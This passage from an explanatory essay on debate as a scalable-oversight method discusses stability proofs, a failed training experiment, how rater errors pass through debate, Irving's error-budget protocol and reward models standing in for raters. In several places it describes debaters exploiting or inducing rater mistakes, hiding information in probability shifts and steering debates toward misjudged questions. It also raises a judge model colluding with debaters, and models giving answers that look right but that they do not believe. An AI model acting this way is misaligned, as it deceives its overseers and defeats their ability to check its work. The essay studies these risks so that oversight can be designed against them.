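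Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with independent lines of evidence. For the 2025 definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof, using repeated majority votes, that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But somebody has to establish that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell this from seeing three pieces of evidence. For mathematics, the paper suggests that debaters could prove their subclaims in Lean and use the debate only for the uncertain ones.

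Nobody has shown that stability is necessary, or that B has to be as large as the theorem allows. The guarantee concerns average payoffs over many questions, so a single debate can reward the wrong side. A developer can use A's average payoff to check whether training has worked, but a high payoff is good evidence only if B plays close to optimally, because a badly trained B would let A get an equally high payoff with false claims.

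### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started from the same one-billion-parameter model, and stronger commercial models served as judges in place of humans. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth round.

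Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative and its behavior hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

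Guan and Hou's experiment cannot establish their conclusion that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. They reason that good incentives at equilibrium don't mean that ordinary training will reach the equilibrium. But their models were very small by 2026 standards, their debates had few levels, and a prover that cannot produce relevant subclaims isn't yet playing the game that the theorem describes. They also trained the estimator directly on the judges' verdicts about subclaims, which the protocol would not provide, since it asks for only one human answer per debate. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

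## When the human answers are wrong

Even if both debaters play perfectly, the verdict depends on what a rater says about the disputed entry, and the rater may be mistaken. The formal model cannot describe such a mistake, because it treats the answers of the human-judgment oracle O as correct. We therefore need a second oracle, O*, which gives the answers that raters ought to give. For a contract clause, O* might give the answers that competent lawyers would reach with unlimited time. For the question of whether a bridge will hold, it gives the true answer. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* draws the same distinction for training in general, between a reward signal R, such as the approval of fallible annotators, and an inaccessible signal R* that rewards correct answers.

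### What the protocol passes on

The theorems about debate hold for every oracle, including one that is often wrong. If the honest side follows a correct protocol, the verdict is M^O(x), the output of M when the oracle O gives the raters' answers. The developer wants M^O*(x), the output when the oracle O* gives the ideal answers. So the verdict is right only if M gives the same output on x with both oracles.

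Nothing in the debate makes the two outputs agree. Suppose raters overlook the last comma in the pets clause and would approve the clause. B knows what the landlord wanted and disputes A's answer of yes. V asks a rater, the rater says yes, and B loses. After enough debates like this, B learns not to raise the objection, and A learns that such clauses are acceptable. Debate therefore preserves the raters' errors, because an honest debater, in the formal sense, is one that correctly predicts what raters will say, including their mistakes.

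M can also fail when every answer is ideal. Buhl and colleagues describe a false argument that defines the same term differently in different subclaims. Each rater sees one subclaim and judges it correctly, so nobody notices the switch. Buhl and colleagues add that cross-examination can prevent this but prover-estimator debate does not.

### Two tasks with a thousand questions

How much harm wrong answers do depends on M. Suppose two tasks each involve asking O 1,000 questions, and O differs from O* on 30 of the questions in each task, or 3%.

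The first task is to decide whether at least 400 of 1,000 abstracts concern how students learn. With O*, 600 of the answers are yes. Thirty wrong answers would leave the count between 570 and 630, so M would still output 1. Reversing the result would take at least 201 wrong answers.

The second task is to check a lease of 1,000 clauses, all of which must pass. One mistaken no makes M reject a lease whose clauses are all good, and one mistaken yes makes M accept a lease with exactly one bad clause. M also accepts a lease with 30 bad clauses if raters miss all 30, which could easily happen if the drafter put the same confusing comma in each.

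The count is less secure if each answer has a 3% *chance* of being wrong and the errors come together, for example on days when all the raters misunderstand the instructions. On average, 18 of the 600 yes answers will be wrong. Reversing the result takes 201 wrong answers, so it can happen in at most 18/201, or about 9%, of runs. Fractional block sensitivity, the measure that Li and colleagues use, gives the same limit, because it is about 3 for this count and 3 times 3% is 9%. For the lease with only good clauses it is 1,000, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless.

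Chen and colleagues argue that if a few human errors can change a computation's output, the output doesn't mean much. Li and colleagues are also suspicious of arguments that rely on fuzzy judgments and fail when one piece of evidence changes. This advice is good for someone who can choose between several ways of supporting a conclusion. But one bad clause does make a lease defective, so M cannot avoid this sensitivity without answering a different question.

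### Errors that more raters can fix

Some mistakes are random slips that a different rater, or the same rater on another day, would not make. Others happen because most people misread the same question. The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong in each case.

| Raters per question | Each rater slips 3% of the time, independently | 60% of all raters misread the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 60% |
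| 3 | 0.26% | 65% |
| 9 | 0.0003% | 73% |
| 25 | Practically 0% | 85% |

With nine raters per clause, random slips produce a wrong majority on at least one clause of a 1,000-clause lease only about 0.3% of the time. But if most people would misread a clause in the same way, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The stochastic protocol handles independent random errors, as long as M still usually outputs the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave errors on a fixed set of questions as an open problem and suggest two ways to model them. In one, the oracle may be wrong on any set of questions of limited size. In the other, the questions are chosen at random, and the oracle may answer them in any way.

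The two models give very different results for a lease with one bad clause. Suppose raters err only by approving things they should reject. If these errors fall on a random 3% of questions, raters approve the bad clause 3% of the time. If the errors may fall anywhere, including where they do the most harm, a single error on that clause is enough to get it approved.

### Errors that a debater can seek out

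Debaters can exploit raters' mistakes most easily when A proposes the solution, because A then influences the questions. Take the earlier task of finding 12 abstracts that together cover 40 outcomes. Suppose 11 abstracts cover 39 of them, but no abstract contains anything about the last one, sleep. The correct answer is then that no set of 12 covers all 40.

If raters wrongly see evidence about sleep in 3% of the abstracts, A has about 30 candidates for the twelfth place. A can predict which abstracts these are and choose one. B objects truthfully, the raters side with A, and V accepts a false claim. If A had picked the twelfth abstract at random, B would have won 97% of the time. So even when chance determines where raters err, A can search for their errors afterward. The 2023 theorem for tasks with a witness permits this, because it requires only that *some* witness make M output 1 with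 O.

A debater may also cause raters to err through the wording of a question. In the caffeine example of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, V asks raters whether a study has the flaw that A claims, so the question reveals what A wants them to find. If A can also write part of the question, it can choose wording that leads most raters to the wrong answer.

True statements can influence people too. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They study the stochastic protocol, where A can shift its stated probabilities slightly without losing the debate. These shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues measure only the information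 in the debate, not its effect on people, but if raters read the debate, a debater could use this freedom to influence their later answers. They propose that B look for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which requires extra work from the verifier.

### A separate claim about M

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute post from 2025, Irving writes the human oracle as

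H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. H therefore assigns each question a distribution over answers, much like the stochastic oracle. His assumption that a full run of M would give a safe answer then becomes a separate claim, "M(H) is safe."

For this claim to hold, M must query people often enough to overcome random noise. Where people are systematically wrong, it must also reach the right answer through different questions. Irving considers this a strong requirement. He proposes starting from the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but nobody knows which ones.

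His protocol lets B overrule some human answers. B chooses a rule that marks questions and can rewrite the answer to any marked question, but the rule can mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that withstands errors on any set of questions B could mark.

Suppose ε is 3% and μ gives each of the 1,000 questions the same weight. In the abstract count, B can change 30 answers from yes to no, which leaves 570 yes answers, and A still wins. In the lease, B needs to change only one answer, so A loses even if every clause is perfect, and the protocol rejects good leases along with bad ones.

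The rule also helps when A searches for mistakes. In the task with 40 outcomes, there are 40,000 possible questions, one for each pair of abstract and outcome. B can mark the 30 questions about sleep that raters misjudge, and A can no longer use them. But B can mark 3% of all the questions, or 1,200, which is far more than it needs. Suppose a valid set exists, and only 50 abstracts mention memory. B can mark the memory questions for those 50 abstracts, change the answers to no, and defeat every valid set.

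Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on the post, using the example of an oracle that outputs whether a program eventually stops. The answers relevant to any one program are such a tiny share of the total that B could change all of them. In the example with abstracts, ε would have to be at least 0.075% for B to mark the 30 errors, and below 0.125% to keep B from blocking true claims about memory. A developer who doesn't know where the errors are can't calculate that range.

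Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answer to check against. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a more expert team more time, then compare those with the ordinary raters' answers. This also requires knowing μ. He also suggested raising ε until it starts to hinder useful work and then lowering it slightly, but conceded that this would set ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

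Choosing μ is itself a problem. Suppose people answer all ordinary questions correctly except for one strange type, which makes up one in a thousand and which they always get wrong. Measured on ordinary questions, ε is only 0.1%, but if trained debaters steer every debate toward the strange type, every human answer will be wrong. The developer can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but still has to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

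A rule that covers every possible question is also too large for B to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of B, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Anyone can query Cliff to find out whether it would reject a question, and it restarts from the same saved state each time. V tests Cliff on a random sample of questions from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many, which requires no human answers. But Cliff has to anticipate the whole debate. Irving does not know how to build the rule gradually during the debate, because questions from different parts of M may overlap.

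Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to misjudge. This avoids a budget of arbitrary rewrites, but it only works for known weaknesses. Li and colleagues propose a protocol in which B wins immediately if A's argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims. They designed it to expose lies by A, but requiring stable arguments also limits the effect of raters' mistakes. If the sensitivity is 4 at every level, a 3% chance of error in each human answer becomes at most a 12% chance of a wrong result after one level of subclaims and 48% after two, but after three levels the limit exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

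### How much raters' answers vary

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, objected that a single error rate is too simple a description of people. He argued that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or ill, and that a manipulator can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. Several recent studies give an idea of how much answers vary between people, over time and with wording.

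*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts independently judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. If every pair has one better report, at least one expert is wrong in every disagreement, so the experts' average error rate is at least 14%. The abstract count would tolerate this error rate if the wrong answers were spread evenly, but the lease would not. Two reports may also be good in different ways, in which case the experts disagree because they value different things, and neither is mistaken.

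People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 participants chose between pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so even if the comparisons were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

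Wording also affects people's answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reanalyzed ratings in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The data included seven pairs of similar prompts rated by the same people, with 673 observations from 100 annotators. Three of the pairs had the same meaning in different words, and the researchers counted scores up to 15 points apart as consistent. In a small additional survey with minimal wording changes, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to equivalent prompts. This figure is only a rough indication because the survey was not designed as a controlled experiment.

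Other results are more encouraging. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet different annotators often disagreed, especially about meaning. Their agreement was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So people can have stable opinions that differ from one another. Even a one-point change can matter in debate, because it may turn a yes into a no.

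The model's assumption that earlier questions don't affect later answers also has some support. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens did not affect how they handled the next seven. But annotators with a more favorable view of AI left more of the system's errors uncorrected. This is a reason not to show raters the answer A recorded, since some may simply accept it.

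Raters can also agree very closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. Such raters would be easy for A and B to predict, but they could still all be wrong. When a question has one right answer, disagreement shows that somebody has made an error, but an error that everybody shares produces no disagreement. To find shared errors, the developer needs questions whose answers it knows independently. Buhl and colleagues suggest using mathematics for this, but acknowledge that raters who do well at mathematics may do worse on questions without checkable answers.

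### A reward model in the rater's place

If a trained reward model answers V's queries, it acts as a third oracle, Ô. The protocol then returns M^Ô(x), which is right if it equals M^O*(x). Buhl and colleagues divide the argument for a simulated judge into two claims, that people make only limited systematic errors about reality and that the simulation makes only limited systematic errors about people. They worry that a capable judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

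A reward model can average out random rating errors because it learns from many ratings of similar cases. But if a few careless ratings have trained it to approve a type of bad clause, it will approve clauses of that type in every debate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that temporary changes in raters' condition distort their labels, and that the distortion persists in the reward model and in any model developers train with it.

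The model trained on the experts' comparisons of research reports predicted human preferences correctly in 65.68% of test cases. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases. But a model could exceed 71.4%, because one that always predicted the more popular answer would match a randomly chosen expert at least as often as a second expert does, and usually more often. Many of the model's errors may therefore have nothing to do with ambiguity.

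An error rate measured on ordinary examples may also understate the error rate in debate. After finding that slight preferences were unstable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on comparisons where a participant had called one response much better. This gives cleaner test data, but a debater looking for errors has an incentive to choose the close cases that such a test leaves out.

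The debaters can find those cases by trial and error, since a reward model can answer millions of queries. Anthropic warns that a model that understands the difference between R and R* well may learn to exploit it by giving answers that look right to the overseer but that the model does not believe. Competition between A and B does not prevent this, because B loses if it objects to a bad clause that Ô approves, even if every human rater would agree with B.

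AI judges can also respond to irrelevant context. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI evaluators compared the style of two texts and explained their choices, then did so again after the researchers swapped the labels showing which text a human wrote. The study covered 5,846 pairs of explanations. When an evaluator reversed its view of which text was better by some criterion, the change favored the text labeled as human 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the criterion. If an AI judge stands in for O, M should leave out labels and other details that should not affect the answer.

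Using a reward model also weakens the original reason for debate. The model can answer all 1,000 questions about a lease without human work, so a developer could run M in full and skip the debate. Debate would still save computing time when M is very long. It would also produce useful questions for people to check, because B points to the entries where it predicts it will win. If V sent a random 1% of these disputed questions to human raters, a million debates would need at most 10,000 human answers. The developer could then measure how often Ô differs from O on the questions that trained debaters raise. Comparing O with O* would still require a better source of answers than the raters.
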